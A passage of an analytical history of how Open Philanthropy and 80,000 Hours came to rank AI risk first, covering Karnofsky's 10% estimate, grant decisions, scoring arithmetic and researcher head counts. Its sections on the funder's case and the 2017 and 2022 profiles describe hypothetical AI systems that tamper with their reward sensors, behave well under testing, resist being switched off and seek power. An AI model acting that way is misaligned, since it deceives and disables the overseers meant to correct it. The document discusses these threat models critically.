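- Yudkowsky and Bostrom supplied the comparison with evolution. Humans dominate other species because of an intellectual advantage that took relatively little time to evolve, so a further advantage of similar size might matter just as much. Staff described these as their impressions and said they had not documented the factual claims.
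- Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford doctoral student who advised the funder, supplied reasons from machine learning. For example, people may lose the ability to understand or override opaque systems as they hand more decisions to them.
- Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley, supplied much of the material on misuse. He worried that one country's expected lead in military AI could upset nuclear deterrence.

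Two steps in the argument are hard for an outsider to check. Staff believed that nobody clearly knew how to build an advanced agent that avoids all these problems, and that machine learning had progressed much more in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring good goals. They wrote in footnotes to both claims that they could not easily summarise their reasoning, which came from reading and informal conversations.

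The funder's staff gave no probability of catastrophe. The report's forecasts came from a survey in which many AI researchers gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, machines would do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Staff said they had not vetted these answers. They also listed ways the danger might not arise: AI might stay narrow for a long time, tools might come before agents, and progress past human level might be slow, as it was in chess. They still favoured preparing for the danger.

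Staff also argued that the open letter that followed the FLI conference, in which prominent researchers asked for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial", was a reason for concern whether or not the signers had thought about losing control of AI. If they were worried about it, that was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they had signed without thinking about it, the best-placed people were not paying attention. Neither reading supports Karnofsky's earlier assumption that the experts had strong counterarguments, though the argument sounds as if nothing could count against the risk.

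### The 10% estimate

In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years was 10% or more. The rest of the case depends on this number. By "transformative AI" he meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, whether or not it is superintelligent. He was fairly confident that a full investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that the chance was at least 1%.

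He started with the obvious evidence. The survey he found most useful asked AI researchers by what year there would be a 10% chance of human-level machines. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he thought respondents had mostly answered off the cuff. Estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power were compatible with human-level machines within 20 years, but he learned little from them about AI's abilities. Muehlhauser, who by then worked for the funder, had reviewed this evidence in a separate study.

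Recent progress impressed Karnofsky more. The best error rate in a well-known image recognition contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Similar methods had improved speech recognition and helped a computer beat a top professional at Go. Karnofsky concluded that a few general methods might be enough for transformative AI, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs as important as deep learning.

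Karnofsky gave the most weight to an unpublished exercise. Amodei, Steinhardt, Chris Olah, another machine learning researcher, and three other early-career researchers listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do but machines could not yet do, and discussed how researchers might solve each one. He reported that the list did not seem especially long, that many of the solutions might overlap, and that no problem clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the participants' own guesses came to 10% or more.

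He did not know whether the group would ever publish the list. He called Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt "close friends" and noted that they were junior and did not represent the field. He also marked which parts of his argument a reader could check. The surveys and trends were open to anyone, but he did not think they justified the estimate by themselves. He could think of no way for outsiders to reach his view on the core open problems except to build their own trusting relationships with technical advisers or become experts.

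The estimate falls short as a written justification, and Karnofsky said as much. But he explained that a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower guesses from the advisers, could have reduced it. He was therefore doing more than refusing to rule something out, and he distinguished the estimate on that basis from the Pascal's Mugging arguments he had rejected in 2012. By comparison, he gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, because he could name several slow and difficult steps on the way.

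Scientists knew fairly well what growing meat would take, but nobody knew what building transformative AI would take. A short list of known obstacles to AI may therefore mean that few exist, or that people do not yet understand the problem well enough to see them. Karnofsky acknowledged that the group might have missed many problems, but he still thought a figure below 10% would have no solid justification. A sceptic could reasonably ask why 10% was the default.

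Open Philanthropy later restated the estimate as a chance of at least 10% by 2036. *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* called the view "very contentious".

### From powerful AI to a reason to give

An estimate of when AI will transform the world does not say whether it will do harm, or whether a donor can help. Karnofsky turned to those questions in the second May 2016 post, *The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He did not put the case as a formula, but its structure is roughly this:

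chance that work now prevents a catastrophe = (chance of transformative AI in the period) × (chance that it would otherwise cause a catastrophe) × (share of that risk that work now can remove)

He gave a number only for the first factor. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 10%. If the other two are 20% and 10%, the work has a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If both are 1%, the chance is 1 in 100,000. Most of the disagreement about whether to fund AI safety could therefore be about the two factors he didn't estimate numerically.

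Open Philanthropy distinguished misuse, in which someone uses AI to seize power or do great damage, from accidents, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goal. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but likely enough to matter given the stakes. He had heard very different opinions and thought he might change his own within a year.

He gave an example of how an accident could happen. Engineers train some systems by giving them a numerical reward, such as the score in a video game. A much more capable system acting in the real world might find that it could get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from turning it off or changing it back. It might pass every test and start doing this only once it had learned enough about the world. This example is closer to the machine learning of the time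 than the paperclip factory is, and it partly answers Garfinkel's later complaint that the arguments relied on toy cases.

The third factor had been Karnofsky's biggest reservation. He used to think current technical work would be useless because transformative AI would rely on different methods. He changed his mind partly because the 20-year estimate made current methods more likely to matter, and partly because advisers had shown him problems that researchers could start on straight away. The first reason means that the unpublished list of open problems supports both the urgency of the cause and the usefulness of working on it.

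To test his views, staff requested 35 conversations with AI researchers they did not know well, and held 25. They sought out critics in particular and met fewer strong sceptics than they expected. But a few prominent researchers they expected to be highly sceptical declined to talk, and most of the researchers they spoke to had not thought much about the risks. The conversations were confidential, so readers saw only the funder's summary. The conversations are weak evidence that the risk is real and somewhat better evidence that the field had no well-known refutation.

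Karnofsky warned of an "echo chamber" of his closest advisers and other effective altruists. He expected Open Philanthropy to commit mainly senior staff time in the first year, and said it could be a long time before it recommended large sums. It made its first multimillion-dollar AI grant in August 2016 and the $30 million grant to OpenAI the next spring.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016, Open Philanthropy published Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which describes how he had come round since the 2012 critique. The largest change came from *Superintelligence*, though not because he found new arguments there. He had skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

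Public figures praised Bostrom's book. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak to him, and none of the AI researchers used his distinction between tools and agents. The FLI conference then convinced him that the experts had no strong unstated counterarguments. He decided that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

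This makes it harder to date the argument that persuaded him. He had known the basic reasoning since 2007, and in 2014 and 2015 he learned how other people responded to it. It is sensible to take those responses into account, but bad replies from people who have barely studied a question are only modest evidence that the original argument is good.

Some of his reasons were about the technology. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Deep learning made it hard to see how a system reached its answers, which a safe tool would need to show. These points answer much of his second objection from 2012. He answered the third less directly. The 2015 report still listed the possibility that narrow systems would transform the world first, but as an uncertainty rather than a reason to withhold money.

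He acknowledged that his opinions of AI risk and of effective altruists reinforced each other. He came to trust the community more partly because it had worried about AI early, and he gave its arguments about AI more credit because he trusted it. He had other reasons for changing both opinions, including long conversations with people such as Carl Shulman, whose knowledge and critical reading impressed him. Still, someone who doubted the AI argument from the start would not count the community's early worry as a success, and so would have less reason to trust the community about AI.

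Karnofsky expected readers to ask about his friends as well. He shared a house with Beckstead and called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". Outsiders can't verify that it was minor, and people are not very good at judging such influences on themselves. But he volunteered the information, which gives critics more evidence than most donors provide.

### What the early grant write-ups argued

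The pages explaining individual grants are mostly about the grantees. For the risk itself, they send readers back to the blog.

Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Russell. It argued that a university centre would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and would establish AI safety as part of mainstream computer science. Staff had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields and found that successful efforts very commonly included new centres. They considered Russell more focused on the risks they cared about than any comparably senior academic they knew of. They also forecast a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of their advisers. The forecast covers the centre's success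 as an institution, which it could achieve without making AI any safer.

Open Philanthropy examined the MIRI grant far more closely. It asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results, mostly about how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it cannot yet prove. Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four written papers, and eight outside academics also took part. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

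The reviewers were not impressed overall, although one praised one of the papers as work that few computer scientists could do. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, the scenario that made the cause urgent for Karnofsky. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably would not be impressed without much more discussion, whether or not it had made real progress.

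Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year after deciding against about $1.5 million a year for two years. Staff thought their own assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work. They also wanted more people thinking about AI safety in different ways, and to reward MIRI for having written about it in depth as early as 2001. Part of the money was to thank MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. MIRI announced on 6 September 2016 that the grant was still the largest it had ever received.

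A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year. A very positive review of a MIRI result by one outside machine learning researcher had helped change the staff's assessment. The funder judged MIRI's mathematics by demanding standards and was willing to fund work that failed them. It did not examine the risk nearly as carefully in either write-up.

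In its March 2017 write-up on OpenAI, Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit of its $30 million to come from a partnership with OpenAI, which included a board seat for Karnofsky, rather than from the extra research the money would buy. It also disclosed that Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of its technical advisers who worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

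Amodei was involved at nearly every stage, from the 2012 draft to the technical review of MIRI, so the advice came from fewer independent sources than a reader might assume from the number of documents. None of this suggests bad faith, and few people at the time both understood machine learning well and had thought about its long-term risks.

### Two policies about evidence and openness

Open Philanthropy had said in advance that it would sometimes act without the kind of written case its critics wanted. In April 2016, a month before the AI posts, Karnofsky published *Hits-based Giving*, which compared philanthropy to venture capital, where most investments disappoint and a few enormous successes make up for the rest. He argued that a funder looking for such successes should not insist on strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, because causes with all three usually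 have funders already. He added that Open Philanthropy did not expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing.

Accepting that most bets may fail, and that the funder cannot fully explain them, is a reasonable answer to someone who thinks every grant needs proof, but it also makes mistakes harder to detect. A failed bet does not show that the policy was bad, and outsiders cannot easily tell a well-judged failure from a careless one. Karnofsky's promise to formally review AI's priority after about a year was one safeguard. His refusal to rely on tiny probabilities was another, since errors in a 10% estimate can eventually become visible.

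The second policy reduced what the public could read. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published detailed accounts of most grants. Karnofsky changed this in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, which Coefficient Giving dates to 16 September, ten days after MIRI announced its grant. Staff would still write about some grants in detail, but Open Philanthropy wrote in a note on the change that this would "no longer be the default".

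The grants to FLI, the Berkeley centre and MIRI before the change total about $7.2 million, less than 4% of what Open Philanthropy awarded for AI through 2021. The Berkeley centre's 2016 grant came with several pages on the reasons, the budget, other funders and the forecast. The 2021 renewal was more than twice as large, at $11,955,246 (a figure updated in 2024), and the public explanation was that the money would let the centre expand its research and student training.

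The loss mainly makes it harder to judge whether the money went to the right groups. It affects the argument about AI risk less than it seems to, because even the detailed pages mostly took the risk for granted.

### AI beside biosecurity and other causes

The 2015 AI report was one of a series of cause investigations that covered much the same questions: what the problem is, what a donor could do and who else is working on it. Open Philanthropy lists a report on atomically precise manufacturing, a proposed technology for building objects atom by atom, dated two months before the one on AI. The funder had also investigated biosecurity and made it a focus area.

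In a report on pandemics, a reader can start from known deaths, such as the tens of millions from the 1918 influenza, and ask how often such outbreaks happen and how much worse an engineered one might be. The AI report had no comparable historical record, and its central steps relied on analogy, opinion surveys and advisers' judgment. Its claim that the problem was neglected was easier to check. Governments already spent billions of dollars a year on biodefence, whereas the AI report could list only five small or new institutes.

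Atomically precise manufacturing is a fairer comparison because it was just as speculative. Nobody had built it or could reliably predict when it would arrive. Open Philanthropy did not make it a focus area, so high stakes and an intriguing theory were not enough. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that he treated AI differently because it was advancing quickly, there was a believable path from current methods to transformative ones, and nobody could name a clear obstacle. He thought no other development he had considered had all of these features. But he also said that he had not investigated many of the alternatives to his own satisfaction, so his claim that AI stood out was based on an uneven comparison.

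The funder wrote at least as much to justify AI as it did for other causes, but it set a lower standard for how much of the case a reader could verify. By the end of 2016 it had published a cause report on AI, two long posts, a study of forecasts and a personal history of the decision. Readers could check the main premise for biosecurity in the public record, but the one for AI depended on a private list of research problems and the guesses of six young researchers.

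Open Philanthropy was then slow to publish a fuller case. Among its key writings on the risks, it lists nothing between Karnofsky's May 2016 post and a report on power-seeking AI that its staff finished in 2021. It made most of its AI grants between those two dates.

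## Career advice: when 80,000 Hours ranked AI safety first

80,000 Hours put AI at the top of its list of the world's problems in 2016, about a year after Open Philanthropy made AI a priority and before most of the grants. It has kept AI there since. It gave readers a short case for this ranking at first and did not publish a long one until August 2022.

80,000 Hours takes its name from the hours in a typical career: 40 a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. It gives free, donor-funded advice, mostly to students and recent graduates. Staff think the choice of problem may matter more than anything else about a job, so they publish a ranking of problems. A few people at a foundation decide on a grant, but thousands of people in the movement make their own career decisions privately. Because the rankings are dated, they show what the movement's main source of career advice was telling those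 people to do, and when.

80,000 Hours' rankings were not an independent check on Open Philanthropy's choice. Todd (2016) names Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead as the organisation's trustees in the acknowledgements of its career guide, *80,000 Hours*, and Beckstead also investigated Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. 80,000 Hours staff based their scoring system on Open Philanthropy's framework, with help from FHI.

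### From an example to first place

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* (January 2014) rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on importance, tractability and "uncrowdedness". Research into which causes matter most shared the top score with promoting effective altruism. Global catastrophic risks came third, with high marks for importance and uncrowdedness but only 2 for tractability. AI appeared in that category as one example of a dangerous new technology, alongside synthetic biology, and staff called their concern about such technologies "unusual". They described the ratings as informed guesses and did not give their full reasoning. They also warned that they might be biased, since 80,000 Hours and its parent charity worked on the top two causes.

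*The four big challenges*, by 80,000 Hours, gave AI more prominence. It was probably written in 2015, since it mentions recent public support from Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. Extreme poverty still came first and factory farming second. Under catastrophic risks, staff wrote that AI might not be the most immediately pressing danger but could be an especially serious one, with only a handful of researchers working on it. The four challenges were the causes most popular with the community, so their order is weak evidence of which causes staff thought best.

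The first full profile of AI risk came out in April 2016, soon after the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. 80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (2016) announced it in a few paragraphs. The same month, Wiblin's *Health in poor countries problem profile* (2016) made the case for that older cause. Todd's guide, printed later that year, put AI first in a list of ten and health in poor countries last.

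| Date | AI risk | Top of the list | Global health or poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An example within the third of 11 causes | Prioritisation research and promoting effective altruism | Sixth |
| About 2015 | Singled out within the third of four causes | Extreme poverty (a list by popularity) | First |
| Late 2016 | First of ten | AI risk | Tenth |
| 2017 to 2021 | First | AI risk | Below the top tier |

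In 2016, AI, a catastrophic risk, took first place from promoting effective altruism and research on priorities, general-purpose causes that had appealed to people who were unsure what to work on. Global health was already sixth in 2014, so staff had stopped putting poverty first at least two years before they put AI first. Benjamin Todd recalls in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* that he and his colleagues focused on global health at the start. By their own later account, in 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, they moved on to factory farming and then to future generations.

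### How the scores work

80,000 Hours scores each problem on the three parts of the cause-area test, with tractability renamed "solvability". Staff add the three scores, although the factors themselves multiply. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains that the scores are logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers behind them. Two extra points mean ten times as much good per extra person:

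how many times more good = 10^(difference in points ÷ 2)

Todd's guide prints every score, so a reader can check the gap between the top and bottom of the 2016 list.

| | AI risk | Health in poor countries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale (out of 14) | 14: research could cut extinction risk by at least one percentage point | 13: easily prevented disease costs 200 to 500 million years of healthy life a year | AI +1 |
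| Neglectedness (out of 11) | 11: $1 million to $10 million a year | 2: about $300 billion a year | AI +9 |
| Solvability (out of 5) | 2: unclear how to approach it | 5: known treatments need scaling up | Health +3 |
| Total | 27 | 20 | AI +7 |

A seven-point lead corresponds to a factor of about 3,200, so Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, a short reference entry, described AI as over a thousand times more promising. 80,000 Hours' own explanation is more cautious. Its staff treat a lead of three points or less as a close call, and they doubt that real differences are as large as the largest gaps in the scores.

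Most of AI's lead comes from neglectedness, where the comparison favours AI because it sets a narrow slice of AI research against an entire sector. The $300 billion is everything spent on health in the least developed countries and India, much of it on things no effective altruist would choose to fund, while the AI figure covers only a few groups working on superintelligence. Staff made this comparison even though they warn in the same explanation that narrowly defined problems tend to rank above broad ones, and that malaria would look more pressing than global health as a whole.

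### What the ranking owes to the probability of catastrophe

The scale score for AI rests on one estimate. Todd put the risk of extinction from AI within 200 years "in the order of 10%" and assumed that a research programme could remove at least a tenth of that. Keep the tenth and everything else fixed, and each tenfold cut in the probability takes two points off AI's total:

| Assumed risk of extinction from AI | AI's total | What it would tie with |
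|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | Nothing (first place) |
| 5.6% | 26.5 | Promoting effective altruism |
| 1% | 25 | Global priorities research |
| 0.1% | 23 | Factory farming |
| 0.003% | 20 | Health in poor countries |

AI safety's first place therefore depended on the risk estimate, and anyone who thought the risk was 5% should have put promoting effective altruism first. Its lead over global health was much more secure, and would disappear only if the probability fell to about 1 in 32,000. A sceptic who thought the risk was one in a thousand would still have found AI well ahead of health on these scores. Karnofsky had refused to rely on tiny chances of enormous benefits, but this arithmetic allows them. 80,000 Hours did not need a tiny chance to reach its conclusion, since it believed the risk was around 10%.

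The comparison also needs an exchange rate between preventing extinction and preventing disease. In the scoring guide, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth as much as saving a billion years of healthy life every year. For people alive in 2016, one percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to roughly 75 million lives, or 3 billion years of life if each person had 40 years left. Saving a billion healthy years annually would match that in three years. If those health gains lasted for 30 years, someone who cared only about people already alive would lower AI's score by two points, and by more if the catastrophe was likely to come after most of them had died. AI would probably still rank first. A committed longtermist would think the guide far undervalues reducing extinction risk. Staff call these trade-offs "extremely uncertain" and say they do not fully explain their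 reasoning, which is a large omission given how much the scores depend on them.

In February 2017, 80,000 Hours (2017) announced a new version of the system. Solvability had been a general impression, but it now meant the percentage of a problem that doubling the resources devoted to it would solve. Neglectedness now counted only money spent with the aim of solving the problem. The maximum scores also rose, so totals from the two years can't be compared directly.

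Under the new rules, AI scored 15 out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. Wiblin's inputs were a 1 to 10% risk of serious catastrophe within 100 years, $10 million a year of funding, and a 1% reduction in the risk from doubling the effort. A scale score of 15 corresponds to a risk of about 3.2%, midway between 1 and 10% on a logarithmic scale, so doubling the effort would reduce the risk by 0.032 percentage points. Doubling the field would take about 100 people, which gives each of them about one chance in 300,000 of preventing a catastrophe.

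No comparable published score for global health under the 2017 rules is available, but 80,000 Hours' *Global health* gives enough data for a rough one. The burden of disease would score 13 for scale. Spending of $300 billion is too high for the neglectedness scale, so it scores zero. Even if doubling that spending solved the whole problem, which would score 8 for solvability, the total would be 21, six points below AI's.

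Outsiders disputed the inputs to the ranking. Sadoff, in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, a student critique from 2020, argued that a 1% reduction in risk was so negligible that the community should reconsider the cause. The small percentage is not enough to support that conclusion, because a small share of a very large risk may still be worth more than most charities can offer. But Sadoff was right to single out the figure. AI's score would fall by two points if doubling the effort removed 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, and the main text of the profile gives no evidence for one figure over the other. *Best problems to work on?*, a blog response to the rankings, placed AI third among threats to humanity, behind nuclear war and biotechnology, though possibly first for a group like FHI that could do something about it.

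Staff used judgement as well as the scores to set the ranking. In *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, a later discussion, they explained that one person gathers views from inside and outside the organisation and then decides its position. They also regularly survey specialists and general advisers "who share our values". Choosing advisers this way is sensible for an organisation that wants to act on those values, but it makes the advisers' agreement weaker evidence that the ranking is right.

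### What the 2017 profile argued

*Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, by research director Wiblin (2017), was 80,000 Hours' fullest case for working on AI safety in these years. It is roughly 6,000 words long without its notes. About half of that is career advice, and about 500 words explain why a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

Wiblin started with when advanced AI might arrive, citing a survey of the 100 most-cited computer scientists in AI. Only 29 answered, and more than half of them thought machines would probably be able to do most human jobs by 2050. He took AlphaGo as a sign that progress could be sudden, since it went from beating a professional to beating the world's top players within about a year. He then compared humans to gorillas, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species.

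Wiblin explained the danger with a story about a drug company that tells its software to reduce cancer. The software designs a pill that prevents the disease for years, then kills everyone who took it before they can grow old enough to develop cancer. Wiblin wrote that similar accidents would follow from almost any goal that researchers had thought of giving a superintelligent machine, and that such a machine would behave well until it was sure nobody could turn it off.

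This is a short version of the classic argument, with the same weak point that Garfinkel would criticise a year later. Wiblin said that a machine would do "exactly, and literally" what people programmed it to do, but earlier in the same profile he had explained that modern systems learn from feedback instead of following detailed instructions. He did not say why a system trained that way would end up with a goal as literal as the one in the story. He also did not show in the main text how he got from the survey and the story to a risk of 1 to 10%.

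Unlike many advocates, he named his sources, who included Bostrom, Tallinn, Soares and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey. Everyone he named worked on AI risk, funded that work or was otherwise close to it. For further reading, he recommended *Superintelligence*, talks by Bostrom and Stuart Russell, and a popular two-part blog post by Tim Urban.

Wiblin did list opponents and link to them:

- Some researchers thought human-level AI was a long way off.
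- The economist Robin Hanson expected machines to overtake people gradually, with no single one gaining much influence.
- Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that AI could be a passive tool, though Wiblin noted that he had since changed his mind.
- Neil Lawrence, a machine learning academic, doubted that anyone could make useful predictions so far ahead.

He answered them together in a few sentences, writing that a growing share of experts were worried and that nobody has to be certain of a fire before buying insurance. That is a good reason for somebody to work on AI safety, but a poor one for ranking it above pandemics or nuclear war, since the same argument applies to them. Hanson's objection deserved a proper reply, because the cancer story ends in global disaster only if nobody notices the problem and no other system can counter it.

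Wiblin spent longer on the worry that it was too early to start. He replied that, according to the surveys, there was perhaps a 10% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, that the solution might require several insights in sequence, and that early work would at least build a community able to act later. These are reasonable points that don't depend on any particular account of how AI goes wrong.

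### What Hilton added in 2022

On 29 August 2022, 80,000 Hours released *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton 2022), which it called its longest and most in-depth problem profile. Hilton said the profile mainly represented his own views. Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours and one of Garfinkel's interviewers, reviewed it and broadly agreed with its conclusions.

The new profile filled several of the gaps that Garfinkel had pointed out. Compared with the organisation's earlier profiles, these steps were new or got a full argument for the first time:

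- Companies will probably build systems that make and carry out plans and understand the world well enough to see power as useful.
- Such systems could easily end up with the wrong aims, and the obvious ways of preventing this may fail.
- A system with the wrong aims would have reason to seek power, and could permanently disempower humanity. This would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.
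- People might put such systems to use despite the danger, because of competition or because the systems seem safe.
- AI could also do lasting harm without seeking power, for example by strengthening totalitarian governments or helping people to make dangerous technologies.

A reader can check this argument step by step and reject one step without losing track of the rest. The argument doesn't require a single machine to leap ahead of all the others overnight. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, a condensed version by an outside writer, covers fast progress, power-seeking and the other dangers in the same order. Hilton took much of the structure from the report on power-seeking AI that Open Philanthropy's staff had finished in 2021, so these steps were already in print when they first appeared in an 80,000 Hours profile.

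| | Todd (2016) | Wiblin (2017) | Hilton (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | About 10% for extinction in 200 years | 1 to 10% for serious catastrophe in 100 years | About 10% for existential catastrophe in 100 years |
| Yearly spending | $1 million to $10 million | About $10 million | About $50 million |
| People working on it | Not given | Fewer than 100 | About 300 |

Hilton noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others above 50%. On the 2017 scoring rules, his risk estimate, which was higher than the organisation's in 2017, would add one point to AI's total. Growth in spending had made AI less neglected, which would take away about 1.4 points. If solvability stayed at 4, the total would be 26.6, almost the same as in 2017.

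### From a problem to particular jobs

In 2016, Todd's guide offered little advice on how to help with AI safety. It recommended research in philosophy, computer science and mathematics, and otherwise suggested making more people worried about the risk. Staff were less sure what a person could usefully do about AI safety than about any of the other nine problems.

A year later, Wiblin gave much more specific advice. He thought money was now plentiful and good researchers were scarce, so donating from a well-paid job had become a fallback for people who did not fit the other roles. He thought technical research suited people who could complete a doctorate at a top-20 computer science department. People interested in policy could aim for jobs with congressional committees, the White House science office or DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He also asked for managers, accountants and event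 organisers, because about half the staff of a research group do something other than research.

One of his examples was Niel Bowerman, who had studied physics at Oxford and planned a career in climate policy. Bowerman became assistant director of FHI, where he helped to raise £3 million. Todd's guide adds that Bowerman gave up climate advocacy for global health and helped to build Giving What We Can before deciding that catastrophic risks mattered more. His career followed the same path as 80,000 Hours' priorities.

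Wiblin also warned that some of this work could backfire. Telling governments that AI would give them an advantage over their rivals might start an arms race, and sensational publicity could discredit the field. Such a warning was unusual for career advice and made the policy recommendations harder to follow, since a newcomer could not easily tell helpful from harmful work.

Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI whom Wiblin had consulted for the profile, wrote a guide to careers in AI policy and strategy in 2017. 80,000 Hours promoted it with a long podcast interview and invited listeners who wanted to work on AI strategy to apply for personal coaching. In 2018 the organisation published a list of "priority paths", the careers it thought readers should consider first, which included technical AI safety research and AI policy.

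### The 2025 change of focus

80,000 Hours made advanced AI the focus of the whole organisation in 2025. Its new strategy was to help the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can. In June it revised its list of problems to match, as its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains. Staff added a profile near the top on people using AI to seize power, and planned several more on other dangers from AI. They also removed the "meta" problems, which had led the list in 2014.

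80,000 Hours' main worry about AI in 2017 was a machine that follows a bad instruction too literally, and in 2022 it was systems that seek power. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (2026) argues that AI could replace human labour in the most valuable fields and rapidly transform society, which could create many problems at once. AI stayed first in 80,000 Hours' ranking throughout these changes. This looks like Garfinkel's "justification drift", though staff could fairly reply that the technology had changed a great deal in nine years.

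## Head counts: how many people moved into AI safety work

Roughly 25 to 55 people did technical AI safety research in 2015, and roughly 100 to 260 did in 2021. Nobody kept a yearly count at the time, so both ranges come from a list of organisations Stephen McAleese compiled in 2025. Including people in policy, management and graduate school raises the total a lot, and one estimate that did so was about 430 for 2019. Based on McAleese's list, the workforce grew more slowly than Open Philanthropy's grants.

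### Researchers at known organisations

The best count from the time is in Seb Farquhar's 2017 article for AI Impacts. At the end of 2016, MIRI had seven research fellows and was the largest technical group. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived, and OpenAI and Google Brain probably had between 0.5 and 1.5 each. The total for the four groups is 11 to 14. Farquhar based the company figures on conversations and anecdotes about hiring.

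He also found more than 50 organisations with an explicit AI safety programme in 2016, but they spent a total of only about $6.6 million, or $130,000 each on average. Most can't have employed more than one or two people. Some of the apparent growth came from people changing employers, as several key researchers had left nonprofits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. McAleese's figures for 2022 had been 300 and 100. He looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

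McAleese estimated the numbers for earlier years by assuming that every organisation had always been its present size. This gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. It also gives MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI a total of 55 in 2016, when Farquhar had found about a dozen. A reader who was around the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then. McAleese agreed that his figure of about 50 was too high, and suggested that it might be more realistic to assume each organisation started with one person and grew steadily.

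Applying both assumptions to his list of technical organisations gives these totals:

| Year | Every organisation always at its present size | Every organisation growing steadily from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 56 | 25 |
| 2016 | 108 | 34 |
| 2019 | 134 | 65 |
| 2021 | 264 | 104 |

The second column is more believable, though its figure for DeepMind in 2016, about 13 people, is still three or four times Farquhar's. The column also fits Benjamin Todd's offhand guess that there were about 30 technical researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022. The first column's jump in 2021 is mostly a result of the method, which counts everyone a group has hired since it was founded as present from the start. Nine groups on the list were founded that year, including Anthropic with 40 people.

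Both columns show the field growing four- or fivefold in six years. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both depend on the same founding dates. The list could also be missing people. Another reader pointed out that McAleese's revisions repeatedly raised the numbers for past years, as if he kept finding researchers he had missed, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low.

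The total depends on how academics and part-timers are counted. University groups account for 98 of the 264 people in the first column for 2021, so leaving them out would cut the total by more than a third. If 100 engineers at a company each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they could count as 100 people, ten full-time equivalents or nobody, depending on the rule. McAleese tried to include only teams working on safety full-time, and said this could miss many staff at the big companies who work on it occasionally.

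The definition of safety work is even looser for policy. His non-technical list includes 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which mostly study the effects of AI on society today. It also includes 20 at CSET, the Georgetown centre that received the largest AI grant of the period. Readers of the 2022 version had argued that far fewer of CSET's staff worked on safety in the sense effective altruists usually mean.

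### An estimate from the movement's own survey

In 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), Todd started with people instead of organisations. He used the 2019 EA Survey, which asked effective altruists which problems they were working on. Among those who gave themselves the top score for engagement with the movement, AI made up 18% of the answers, more than any other cause. Todd applied this share to an estimated 2,300 highly engaged people and got about 430 working on AI.

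In October 2021 he corrected his description of the figure of about 2,300. He had said it counted people who scored themselves 5 out of 5, but it also included the 4s. The estimate of 430 therefore covers a broader group than he first said. The AI share probably doesn't change much, because he had checked the 4s' answers and found them very similar to the 5s'.

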